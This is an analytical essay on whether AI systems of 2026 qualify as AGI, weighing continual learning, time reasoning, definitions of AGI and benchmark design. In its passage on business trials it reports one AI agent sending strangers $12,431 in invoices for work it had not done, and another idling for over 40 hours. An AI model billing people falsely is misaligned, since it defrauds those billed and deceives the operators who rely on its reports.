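His other argument is that companies can't train agents for every field through repeated trials. A thousand copies of an agent can attempt the same programming task in identical conditions, and software can reward the attempts that succeed. But nobody can rerun a court case or an election a thousand times, and the result may take months. An agent in those fields has to learn from a few ambiguous experiences, as people do.

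Asawa and colleagues found that keeping the whole history worked about as well as anything else they tried, which supports those who would rely on longer contexts. Critics of that approach can point out that the sequences had only tens of problems and that most of the possible improvement was not achieved.

Others consider the problem less important than Patel does. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, quoted in Transformer, expects continued scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human continual learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that language models could transform the world without continual learning. His claim may be true even if AGI turns out to require it.

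### Learning by watching and by acting

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, argue that AI systems lack the ability to direct their own learning, as well as memory. A toddler with a new toy may watch another child, try things at random or ask for help, and switches between these without instruction. With AI, engineers choose the data, the training method and when to stop. Dupoux and colleagues conclude that learning has been outsourced to human experts, and that a deployed model learns "essentially *nothing*". The second conclusion is accurate for the model's weights but leaves out in-context learning.

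The proposal has three parts. The first, System A, learns by observation, building a model of the world by predicting what it will see or read next. Language models learn from text this way. System A works well with large amounts of data, but it has trouble telling causes from correlations and can't decide what data to seek. The second, System B, learns by acting and seeing the results, as a child learns to walk. It can discover new solutions, but it needs a great many attempts.

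Each system can make up for the other's weakness. If a robot were learning to froth milk, System A could learn from watching baristas that the angle of the jug and the sound of the steam matter, which would leave System B far fewer movements to try. System B's attempts would then show which of the two causes the foam.

System M, the controller, would decide when to watch, when to practise and which experiences to learn from. The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own* explains that System M would monitor signals such as prediction errors and uncertainty. For example, if the robot's attempts kept failing in the same way, System M might send it back to watching.

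Developers would produce the controller, System M, through a process modelled on evolution. Within each simulated lifetime, Systems A and B would learn while System M stayed fixed. Over millions of lifetimes, the developers would keep the versions of System M whose agents learned quickly in varied and unpredictable surroundings. This would take enormous computing power and simulators that run faster than real time.

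Dupoux and colleagues call the proposal a high-level roadmap and haven't built the full system, so it isn't evidence that the approach works or that present methods can't reach the same result. It also only partially supports premise 4, that present methods can't close the gap, because Systems A and B would use kinds of learning that developers already use. The main new element is the controller that combines them.

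### Long jobs

Progress on long tasks does not show that models improve with experience, although people sometimes take it as evidence of continual learning. The best-known measure of this progress is the time horizon from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR records how long skilled people take to complete each task in a set, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A time horizon of two hours means that the model completes about half of the tasks that take people two hours, though the model may finish them in ten minutes. The model carries nothing from one task to the next, so a rising time horizon shows only that models can do harder or longer work.

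Running a business seems to be a better test. On 30 November 2026, Andon Labs had Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon start five real businesses each, with $1,000 per business. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the agents had bank accounts, email, web hosting and an advertising budget. They could not contact strangers to sell to them, and they had to deliver within 24 hours. All 15 businesses lost money, according to the results in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*.

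| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

These losses exclude the cost of running the models. Fable's best sellers were same-day funeral programmes and energy reports for builders. It converted 1.7% of ad clicks into sales, compared with about 4% for a typical human-run business. Astra came first by doing very little, and it turned away a customer whose order it could have delivered in time. *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that Andon Labs attributed Astra's decision more to pessimism than to data.

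An earlier trial, described in Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), went worse. Seven agents with $300 each earned nothing in 72 hours. One sent strangers $12,431 in invoices for work it hadn't done, and another put itself to sleep for more than 40 hours.

These trials are weak evidence about learning. Many new businesses run by people also lose money in their first three days, and no people took part for comparison. Twelve sales across 15 businesses gave the agents very little to learn from. A test of continual learning would run for months and check whether an agent made better decisions in the tenth week than in the first, and whether its experience in between caused the improvement.

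Agents do much better in a simulation. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, models run a vending machine business for a simulated year, and GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of about $15,500. Patel's argument predicts this difference, since developers can rerun a simulated shop as often as they like but can't do that with real customers. However, the simulated business also had a year to earn money, while the real ones had just over three days.

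## Whether these gaps count against claims of general intelligence

By December 2026 the best AI systems could forecast about as well as elite human forecasters and master small unfamiliar games, but they kept little of what they learned and often misjudged how much time had passed. Whether these weaknesses rule out AGI depends partly on what the term means. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that Brockman and Huang gave no definition when they said that AGI had arrived. Researchers and companies have proposed several definitions, which differ on what an AI must be able to do and which people it must match.

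### Four definitions

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, allowing for what it knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the new tasks were from that experience. Skill alone doesn't count, because enough practice can make even a poor learner skilful. ARC Prize builds on this idea by defining AGI as a system that can "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". Adapting to the unfamiliar is therefore central to this definition, while a sense of time is one of many skills that people can learn. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that Chollet compares systems with an ordinary person facing a new puzzle.

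*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from a theory of human intelligence, makes each worth 10% of the total, and adapts psychologists' tests to measure them. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%. Both scored zero for long-term memory storage, which covers requests such as summarising the end of a draft novel the user shared the day before.

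The weaknesses with time that critics describe count for very little in that total. The list of abilities has no entry for forecasting or for judging elapsed time. The closest items are remembering when something happened and commonsense questions such as whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread. Adaptation is worth 1%, and the example test for it is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback and the rule then changes without warning. GPT-5 scored zero for adaptation, though it earned 7 of the 10 points for reasoning about new problems in general. Marcus is a co-author, although his own argument treats time as much more important.

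OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, the abilities to reason about time and adapt to new conditions matter only to the extent that the work depends on them.

In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed levels of AGI instead of a single threshold. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a "Competent" AGI performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, an "Expert" AGI at the 90th, and a "Virtuoso" AGI at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" AGI outperforms everyone. Systems had already reached the level below these, "Emerging AGI", by about 2024. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) adds that Morris and colleagues judge a system by what it achieves, not how it does it, and expect a general system to learn new skills.

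| Definition | Whom the AI has to match | Role of time and adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Chollet and ARC Prize | An ordinary person facing a new task | Adaptation is central, and a sense of time is one skill among many |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult | Lasting memory is worth 10%, adaptation 1% and elapsed time nothing |
| OpenAI | People doing most economically valuable work | They matter only if the work depends on them |
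| Morris and colleagues | A chosen percentile of skilled adults | The system must learn new skills, and other abilities count as ordinary tasks |

### Whether general intelligence requires these abilities

According to Premise 1 of the critics' argument, a system is generally intelligent only if it can reason about time, and adapt past patterns to changed conditions, about as well as people can. Some people can't do all of this either. After brain surgery for epilepsy in 1953, Henry Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of events, yet he scored above average on intelligence tests. Musser notes that people with brain damage can lose language and still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Many other people constantly lose track of time and depend on alarms, and nobody doubts their general intelligence.

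A defender of the premise could reply that Molaison needed other people's care for the rest of his life. He could reason about what was in front of him, but he couldn't have learned a new office job. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI models' lack of lasting memory to amnesia, and warn that a system could score 90% overall and still be severely limited by a zero for memory storage. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that such a system should be called generally intelligent, and objects that equal weighting lets high scores elsewhere make up for the zero.

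One remedy, used in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), is to average scores with the geometric mean, which for two scores is the square root of their product. GPT-5 scored 67 out of 100 for recalling ideas fluently and 0 for avoiding invented facts. The ordinary average is 33.5, but the geometric mean is practically zero. A system therefore can't make up for a missing memory by excelling at mathematics. But Molaison's score would also drop sharply, so the measure doesn't match what people usually mean by "intelligent".

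The disagreement arises because "general intelligence" can mean either the capacity to reason about almost anything or the full range of normal human mental abilities. Molaison could still reason about almost anything after losing some of those abilities. AGI usually means matching people across the full range of mental tasks, and by that definition a lack of lasting memory counts against a system, even though it didn't make Molaison unintelligent. A poor internal sense of time is a less serious gap, since people with a poor sense of time can manage with a watch.

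OpenAI's definition makes premise 1 harder to defend, because it covers only "most" valuable work. If 40% of valuable work required months of learning on the job, a system that failed at that 40% could still qualify by outperforming people at the other 60%. Morris and colleagues also say "most tasks", but their definition excludes a system that can't learn new skills.

### Average people, experts and organisations

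Whether premise 2 is true, that current AI systems do these things worse than people, depends on which people the critic means. The best forecasting systems clearly beat the public but only equal superforecasters. In the latest comparison on clock faces, AI did worse than ordinary people. For many other abilities, nobody knows how AI compares with people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Google DeepMind's follow-up to the 2023 levels, acknowledges that existing tests lack robust human comparisons.

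An organisation is much harder to match than a person. A hospital keeps records of patients whom none of its current staff has met, and colleagues can catch one doctor's mistakes. No individual could do as well, so evidence that an AI can't replace a hospital doesn't show that it falls short of a human being. Hendrycks and colleagues rule out this comparison by excluding the combined knowledge and skills of all well-educated people. OpenAI's definition leaves it unclear whether an AI must match organisations, because they do much of the valuable work. The same caution applies to evidence in an AI's favour, since Cassi AI's forecasting system combines several models, while the superforecasters in its comparison worked largely alone.

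Average scores also hide how often a system fails. Marcus's 2022 definition of AGI, quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), requires "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), from the Chinese technology site Huxiu, reports that Astra could work independently for about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but only 70 minutes at 80%.

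### Whether a system includes its tools

People use watches and diaries, and they aren't usually considered less intelligent for it. Bauschard argues that if people get credit for what they accomplish with notebooks and calculators, it isn't obvious why an AI should have to give up its tools.

Hendrycks and colleagues disagree. They describe long contexts and document search as "capability contortions", in which one strength masks a weakness. In their view, a long context only stands in for missing memory and fails on work that builds up over days or weeks. Document search retrieves facts but doesn't give a system the experience a person gains from a month in a job.

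The definitions treat tools differently. Morris and colleagues look only at performance, so what a system achieves with a diary counts. OpenAI's definition also appears to include tools, since an employer pays for finished work. Hendrycks and colleagues want to measure the underlying abilities, so they discount performance that relies on a diary. Under Chollet's definition, it matters whether the model or the tool's builders did the learning. A harness that contains its builders' knowledge of a game gives the model some of the skill it was supposed to acquire.

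A person with a watch still has to decide when to look at it and what the reading means. A clock tool is comparable if the AI agent decides when to call it and works out what follows from the time. In Su and colleagues' study, the harness gave the models a note saying that an appointment had passed, so they did not have to work that out themselves. Critics can fairly exclude that kind of help while still allowing clocks and diaries.

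Some gaps remain even when tools are counted as part of the system. The systems in Asawa and colleagues' test gained little from experience, even with their history or notes available, so premise 2 probably holds for lasting memory even in systems that can keep notes.

| Definition | Are the abilities necessary? | Do current systems fall short? | Does the weaker argument succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|
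| Chollet and ARC Prize | Yes, for adaptation | Not in small games if they keep their reasoning, but probably for skills that take weeks to learn | Probably |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Yes for lasting memory, no for elapsed time | Yes for GPT-5, the newest model in the paper | Yes for GPT-5, because of memory |
| OpenAI | Only if most valuable work depends on them | On some tasks | Unproven |
| Morris and colleagues, "Competent" | Yes, for learning new skills | Probably, for skills that take weeks to learn | Probably |
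| Morris and colleagues, "Emerging" | Only at a low standard | No | No |

The last row is a problem for the flat claim that current systems are not AGI, because on this scale they already counted as the lowest level of AGI in 2024. They may not have risen much since. Todd reports in *Do we already have AGI?* that the 2025 update of the scale still rated the best systems "Emerging" rather than "Competent".

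OpenAI's row doesn't mean that Astra meets the company's definition. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports Astra's scores as 72.6% on operating a computer, 59.3% on realistic office tasks and 41.4% on automating workflows with many steps. In April, MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) cited findings that AI failed at more than 95% of remote freelance projects. Those findings predate Astra, and none of these figures shows how much of the failure was due to problems with memory or reasoning about time. Weak visual perception or careless checking would also lower the scores.

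The weaker argument does little to undermine Brockman's suggestion that people may one day date the AGI era from about now. Astra could mark the start of an era and still have a poor memory, just as the first smartphones lacked much of what people now expect of a phone. Bauschard, who makes that comparison, also points out that a claim about the start of an era is hard to falsify. But Brockman also personally believes that AGI is already here, and the definitions by Chollet and by Hendrycks and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that.

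ARC Prize refuses to call Astra AGI for different reasons. It argues that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, while the real world is more complex and open-ended. It also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, where Astra scored far lower. It doesn't argue that Astra learned the games too slowly, since Astra used 51.7% fewer moves per level than the human baseline. ARC Prize can therefore accept that Astra outperformed people in these games without concluding that it can acquire any skill a human can.

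### What rising scores show about the limits of a method

The stronger argument adds premise 4, that present methods can't close the gap. A low score on one date is poor evidence for this. In March 2026 the best score on ARC-AGI-3 was below 1%, but by September language models could learn unfamiliar games. Before the launch, ARC Prize expected that an AI might need many more moves than people even when it won, but once a leading model had learned how a game worked, it generally played about as efficiently as a person.

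Such jumps may be common. MIT FutureTech cites evidence from METR that language models can go from almost never succeeding at a task to almost always succeeding within a few years. A critic who relies on today's failures therefore has to explain why the next model will fail too.

Rising scores, though, show only that present methods could solve those tests, and companies work hardest on tests that many people watch. Scores for lasting learning haven't risen in the same way. It is also unclear what counts as a present method, since Astra is already more than a model trained to predict text. If a model like this eventually adapts as well as a person, a critic could say that the old method failed and a new one succeeded.

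A better argument for premise 4 would identify an obstacle that more training can't remove. The fixed weights of a deployed model are the best candidate, but developers choose to freeze them, and several groups are testing ways to update them. Hendrycks and colleagues suggested a memory module that keeps adjusting the weights as the model gains experience. They considered a score of 100% "unlikely in the next year", which is a much weaker claim than premise 4.

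The critics' conclusion could also be false even if Premise 4 is true. Language models might never learn on the job as people do, but still become good enough at AI research to invent a system that can. Present methods would then have led to AGI without closing the gap themselves. Forecasts about automated AI research therefore matter to the argument, even though they concern a narrower ability.

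### The mathematical proofs

The mathematics of autumn 2026 is strong evidence against some critics' broader claim that language models can only rearrange what people have already worked out. In October OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems, using about three hours of computing per problem on average, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #189*. In November Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, as Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that governs how prime numbers are distributed.

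Claude couldn't have copied the proof from its training text, because nobody had found one. Much of the proof may rearrange known techniques, as a great deal of human mathematics does. Since Alpöge was involved, the proof shows what a model and an expert can achieve together, not what Claude would have done alone. OpenAI's 90 solutions make it unlikely that the success was a fluke.

However, failed attempts do unusually little harm in mathematics, because mathematicians and software can check a proof and discard a bad one. If OpenAI's models tried all 500 problems, they failed at 410 of them, or 82%. If a company followed an AI's advice on 500 hiring decisions and 410 of the recommendations were bad, it could not tell the good advice from the bad at the time and might need years to discover its mistakes.

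Checking also helps a model improve its own work. Anthropic used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, and the proof-checking program could confirm whether each shorter version was still valid.

Conditions in mathematics also don't change. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes is still sound after 2,300 years, but a regulator who relied on the timetable of the 2007 bank run would have been days too late in 2023. The AI proofs are therefore strong evidence that models can produce something new, but only weak evidence that models handle change well.

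The models were also answering questions that people had asked. Bauschard reports that Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, sees invention as the main remaining gap. In September Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who popularised the term AGI, told Musser that Astra lacked a creative spark and only did faster what he could do himself. Few people could say they were able to prove the Riemann hypothesis themselves, but choosing a problem worth solving is a different ability from solving it.

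### Open-ended work and the forecasts for 2027

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers, though reviewers also reject many papers by people. The results came out in July, before Astra's release. Kapoor and colleagues expect rapid progress and plan to repeat the test with newer models.

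The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the gap in research to close soon. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by Mowshowitz, quotes the group's November 2026 update, whose authors all think AI able to take over AI research will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. The authors also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Mowshowitz puts the chance that AI able to take over AI research will arrive in 2027 at somewhat less than half.

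The group's main evidence is METR's investigation of Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* adds that METR found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but that Anthropic removed the detailed analysis of bottlenecks from the public version. Outsiders therefore can't check the part of the report that matters most for judging whether the trend will continue.

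The group has also revised its forecasts both later and earlier within a year. At the end of December 2025 its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, pushed his forecast later, to about 2030, because progress seemed slow, according to The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds', expert warns*. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median date for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. Another member, Eli Lifland, had expected the AI researcher in about 2030 and now expects it in 2027. These forecasts concern different milestones, and it is sensible to revise them in response to evidence, but dates that move by three years after a single report are very uncertain.

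The two groups disagree partly about how much of AI research is checkable. An agent can quickly find out whether a change to a program makes training faster, but not whether a line of research will matter in two years. People call the ability to judge this "research taste". If most progress comes from large numbers of checkable improvements, the AI Futures Project could be right even if agents still write bad papers. If progress depends on taste, agents will have to learn from slow and ambiguous results, which is the kind of learning they do worst.

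### Why the verdict matters

Forecasts of AGI are hard to compare unless they use the same definition. Demis Hassabis said in early 2026 that AGI "could arrive in 5 years", Todd reports, while Brockman thought in September that it was already here. They may disagree about the technology, or they may mean different things by AGI. The AI Futures Project avoids some of this confusion by forecasting specific abilities, such as doing AI research, instead of AGI.

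Money has also depended on what counts as AGI. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft used to include provisions that would change once OpenAI reached AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues write that the two companies reportedly treated AGI as an AI that could generate $100 billion in profit. They object that the iPhone earned billions without being generally intelligent. Huxiu reports that a fixed term has since replaced the AGI trigger. OpenAI's April 2026 statement of principles also gave AGI less emphasis than its charter had, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

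A law that applied only to AGI would have the same weakness as the old contract. A company might announce AGI to attract investors and deny it to avoid regulation, and the definitions are loose enough to support either claim. Rules based on a specific ability, such as working for a day without supervision, would be easier to apply.

For anyone deciding whether to rely on an AI system, its specific gaps matter more than whether it is called generally intelligent. Huxiu describes a shop in San Francisco that an AI ran on its own. The AI fell behind on the rent and approved staff leave without using judgement, and the shop lost $62,000 in its first four months. The owner would not have predicted these problems from a high score for general knowledge.

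Good test results can also mislead when conditions in use differ from those in the test. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's tests and far worse in hospitals. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors often do because they suspect sepsis. Hospitals need the warning before the doctor acts, so that information would arrive too late to be useful.

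## Tests that would show progress

A test like the one the sepsis tool passed has low construct validity, meaning that it poorly measures the ability it is named after. Some tests of reasoning about time have the same weakness. For example, clock-face puzzles mostly measure visual perception.

For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks presented at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Nearly every paper had a weakness. Only 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, 32.4% compared models with people, and 16.0% used error margins or statistical tests. These percentages are approximate, because reviewers who assessed the same paper agreed only moderately. The review left out tests that companies published on their own.

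Bean and colleagues advise researchers to define an ability precisely, measure its parts separately, and check whether some other skill is affecting the score. About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a particular format, which can be difficult in itself, as the formatting errors in Sakhawat and colleagues' study showed. Testing formatting separately can show how much of a low score comes from that difficulty.

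The questions also have to be representative. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam for students without calculators. Such an exam uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score on it doesn't predict how the model will do with larger numbers. Similarly, a set of date questions that never crosses a leap day would make a model look more reliable than it is.

### New questions and hidden ones

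If a question is older than a model's training cutoff, the model may remember the answer. Models did significantly worse on new problems similar to those in GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, and Bean and colleagues think the likely reason is that the original problems were in the training data. More recent questions reduce this risk but don't eliminate it, since stated cutoffs are unreliable and a search engine can leak later events into a forecasting test.

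Questions also stop being new once somebody publishes them, so testers have to keep some hidden for the next model. This matters even if no company cheats. Bean and colleagues point out that when many teams adopt whatever methods raise scores on one benchmark, the methods gradually come to suit that particular benchmark.

Keeping test questions hidden prevents a model from recalling the answers, but it can still practise on similar questions. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), people wrote all of the foundation's grid puzzles, and each has a different underlying logic, so the solution to one doesn't reveal the solution to another. But a model can still become familiar with the format, as Gemini 3 Deep Think seems to have done. A test of adaptation should therefore occasionally change its format as well as its questions.

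### The same conditions for people and models

A human score is a fair standard only if enough people took the test, under conditions similar to those for the AI systems. *VISTA* describes three sets of games that meet these requirements to different degrees. In the ARC-AGI-3 study, 486 people had up to 30 minutes per game, while the models had no time limit on their reasoning before each move. The limit on people probably mattered little, because the median attempt was much shorter. GameWorld gave people and AI agents the same 100 actions per task, but only two people took part, both graduate students in computer science. AI GameStore recruited 106 people but gave them only two minutes per game.

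Tools can also make a comparison between AI systems and people unfair. ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that let it write and run code. In a maze game with moving guards, Astra wrote one program to find a route, another to handle combat and a third to model the patrols. The human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

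Anyone who publishes a score should name the harness, since the dispute over ARC-AGI-3 showed that the same model can get very different scores in two harnesses. ARC Prize now reports labelled scores from its standard harness and the companies' own adapters side by side. It also has a community leaderboard where builders of custom harnesses report their own scores. ARC Prize warns against treating those scores as evidence of progress towards AGI, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

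Testers should publish the cost as well, because a system with a large enough budget may find an answer by trying thousands of possibilities. Spending more doesn't always raise the score, though. On the standard harness, Astra's best run cost $26,098, while a run at medium effort cost $48,090 and scored much lower.

How a model's cost compares with a person's depends on which costs are counted. ARC Prize notes that it paid its testers mostly for their time. It estimates that the energy a player's brain uses during a game would cost less than a tenth of a cent if bought as electricity.

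### Repeated tries

A model that answers a question correctly once may still be unreliable. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, each with an original and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). About 20% of the questions are public.

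The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, they averaged 85.8%. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4% on this stricter measure.

Random mistakes could produce most of the drop. A model that is right 97% of the time, with its mistakes scattered at random, will get four answers in a row right about 89% of the time (0.97^4 ≈ 0.885). If it always failed the same 3% of families and made no mistakes on the rest, it would score 97% on both measures. The five models also got at least one answer right in every family, so they seem to make occasional mistakes on all kinds of questions rather than lack a few specific skills.

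Occasional mistakes still matter in practice. An agent that makes 20 decisions about dates each day, and gets each one right 97% of the time, will get through only about 54% of days without a mistake.

On *Humanity's First Exam*, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and the exam is not a test of reasoning about time. It also can't show how often models fail at everyday questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues picked original questions on which a leading model's failure would be surprising. In *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, Google invites the public to submit more questions that models get wrong. Choosing questions this way keeps the test difficult, but it makes models look worse than a random selection would.

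People are inconsistent too, so a test of consistency needs repeated human answers. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) gave 70 people everyday problems, such as where Chicago is relative to Ali if he was facing it and then turned right. When participants later retried the questions they had got wrong, their second answers were only moderately consistent with their first. Some of the original mistakes were therefore probably slips, which a single try cannot distinguish from consistent errors in either people or models.

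Repeating a test also helps separate real effects from luck. On ARC-AGI-3's standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 35.2% at "none". A little reasoning may have hurt its play, but it is hard to tell because ARC Prize gives one score per setting without a margin of error.

### A second test of the same ability

A rising score on one benchmark is weak evidence of a general skill. Abbood and colleagues found that training on one set of questions about time hardly helped with another, so when a model seems to have improved, researchers should also test it on a second benchmark that looks different.

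Psychologists check whether a test's scores agree with those from other tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and agree less with those from tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts both checks to 56 AI benchmarks. As a hypothetical example, if models' scores on a new test of elapsed time correlated at 0.6 with scores on another such test and at 0.9 with scores on a general knowledge quiz, the new test would mainly be another measure of general knowledge.

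These correlations are hard to interpret for language models because newer models tend to be better at almost everything, so scores on two unrelated tests can rise together. Training a model on one test and then giving it the other, as Abbood and colleagues did, is more informative because it shows whether improvement on the first carries over to the second.

### A rule that changes without notice

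The critics' main complaint is that AI systems keep applying old patterns after conditions change. The following design, in which all the numbers are invented, would test this directly.

People and a model each play an office clerk who decides which orders need a manager's signature. Orders above £500 need one, but the clerks have to work this out from being told whether each decision was right. They practise until their scores level off, at 90% for the model and 85% for people. The limit then drops to £200 without notice. Over the next 20 orders, the model averages 60% and people average 80%.

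The model has lost 30 points and people have lost 5. To interpret these losses, a tester needs to know what would happen if a clerk ignored the change completely. Suppose three orders in eight are between £200 and £500, where the old rule now gives the wrong answer. A model that kept using the old rule as accurately as before would be right on 90% of the other orders but only 10% of these:

*(5/8 × 90%) + (3/8 × 10%) = 60%*

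The model's score is exactly what it would get if it hadn't adapted at all. People would have scored about 59% if they had ignored the change, but they scored 80%, which means they adapted within the first few orders.

The tester then counts how many orders pass before average accuracy returns to within 2 points of its old level. A week later, the same people and the same model handle new orders without being told whether they are right. Both can use only the notes they chose to write.

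| Measure | People | Evidence for human-like adaptation in the model | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss over the first 20 orders | 5 points | A loss of about 5 points | A loss of 30 points, as in the example |
| Orders needed to recover | 40 | About 40 or fewer | 400, or no recovery |
| Score a week later | 78% | About 78% or higher | About 60% if it has gone back to the old rule, or 50% if it is guessing |

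A model may do well on one of the three measures and poorly on another. If it lost 30 points but recovered after 40 orders, it would be slower than people to notice the change, though it would need no more experience than they do to learn the new rule. If it then scored 50% a week later, it would have adapted during the session but kept none of what it learned.

People have to wait an actual week, but for a model with fixed weights the tester can open a new session with a later date. The model should still do a week's worth of other work in between, since its notes on that work could make the note about the £200 limit harder to find.

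Two further groups of clerks would help explain a poor result. One group would hear about the new limit when it took effect. If the model still fell to 60% when told of the limit, its difficulty would be applying the rule rather than noticing the change. Models can already follow some stated changes very well. *LUDIUS* (2026), which tests how models behave as robots in everyday interactions with people, reversed the social norms it had given them. In 56 of 57 cases where a model had passed under the original norms, it also passed under the reversed ones.

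The other group's limit would stay at £500, but its clerks would receive wrong feedback once. A good learner should mostly stick to the rule after a single surprise. Without this group, a model that gave up its rule after every mistake could look highly adaptable.

The design resembles the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which is probably described in models' training data. A model that recognises the format might predict that the rule will change. The task should therefore look like ordinary office work, and in many runs the rule should stay the same throughout.

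### A test for each ability

No single test can cover all six abilities, so the table lists a suggested test for each, along with a human standard and the most likely way a system could pass without having the ability.

| Ability | Suitable test | Human standard | Most likely false pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working out dates, order and duration | New stories with few dates, each in several wordings | Readers with the same text and the same tools | The model knows how long such events usually last and ignores the story |
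| Knowing the date and how much time has passed | A long job during which some information goes out of date | People who do the same job with a watch | The harness tells the agent what has expired, or the agent rechecks everything |
| Applying past cases to changed conditions | A new problem whose closest precedent is one of many cases from earlier in the job, with one important condition changed | People who handled the same cases and get no hint | The model names the right precedent but would have given the same advice without it |
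| Forecasting | Unresolved questions about trends that could plausibly break | Superforecasters who answer on the same day with the same information | The system copies the market price or predicts that nothing will change |
| Learning an unfamiliar environment | Hidden games in a format that no earlier test has used | All first-time players, including those who give up | The developer trained the model on thousands of similar games |
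| Keeping what it learned | The clerk test, repeated after a week of other work | The same people after a real week, with their own notes | The harness's builders decided what to save, or the model would have passed from a fresh start |

To test forecasting at turning points, testers should choose the questions in advance and score all of them. If they score only the questions on which a trend broke, a forecaster who was right about the odds can still look inaccurate. Testers would also need many questions, because if one trend in 20 breaks, it takes 400 questions to observe about 20 breaks.

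### Tests in preparation

ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will target what the organisers call the "invention gap", with tasks that require a system to create new ideas rather than apply known ones. In September the foundation was also considering how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps build a better version of itself.

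Invention will be harder to grade than the games were. If the designers have an answer in mind, a model might reach it by recombining existing ideas. Otherwise, someone has to judge whether an unexpected answer is good. A high score would weaken the objection that AI systems can't invent, but would provide little evidence about how they handle elapsed time or lasting memory unless the tasks also ran over days or weeks.

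*Continual-ARC* (2026), a test of lasting learning that appeared in November, is meant to measure how systems acquire skills over a "working lifetime". AgentTime already has suitable tasks for testing judgments of elapsed time, and the obvious next step would be to give some of them to people. They would predict how long each task would take, do it, and then estimate without a clock how long they had spent.
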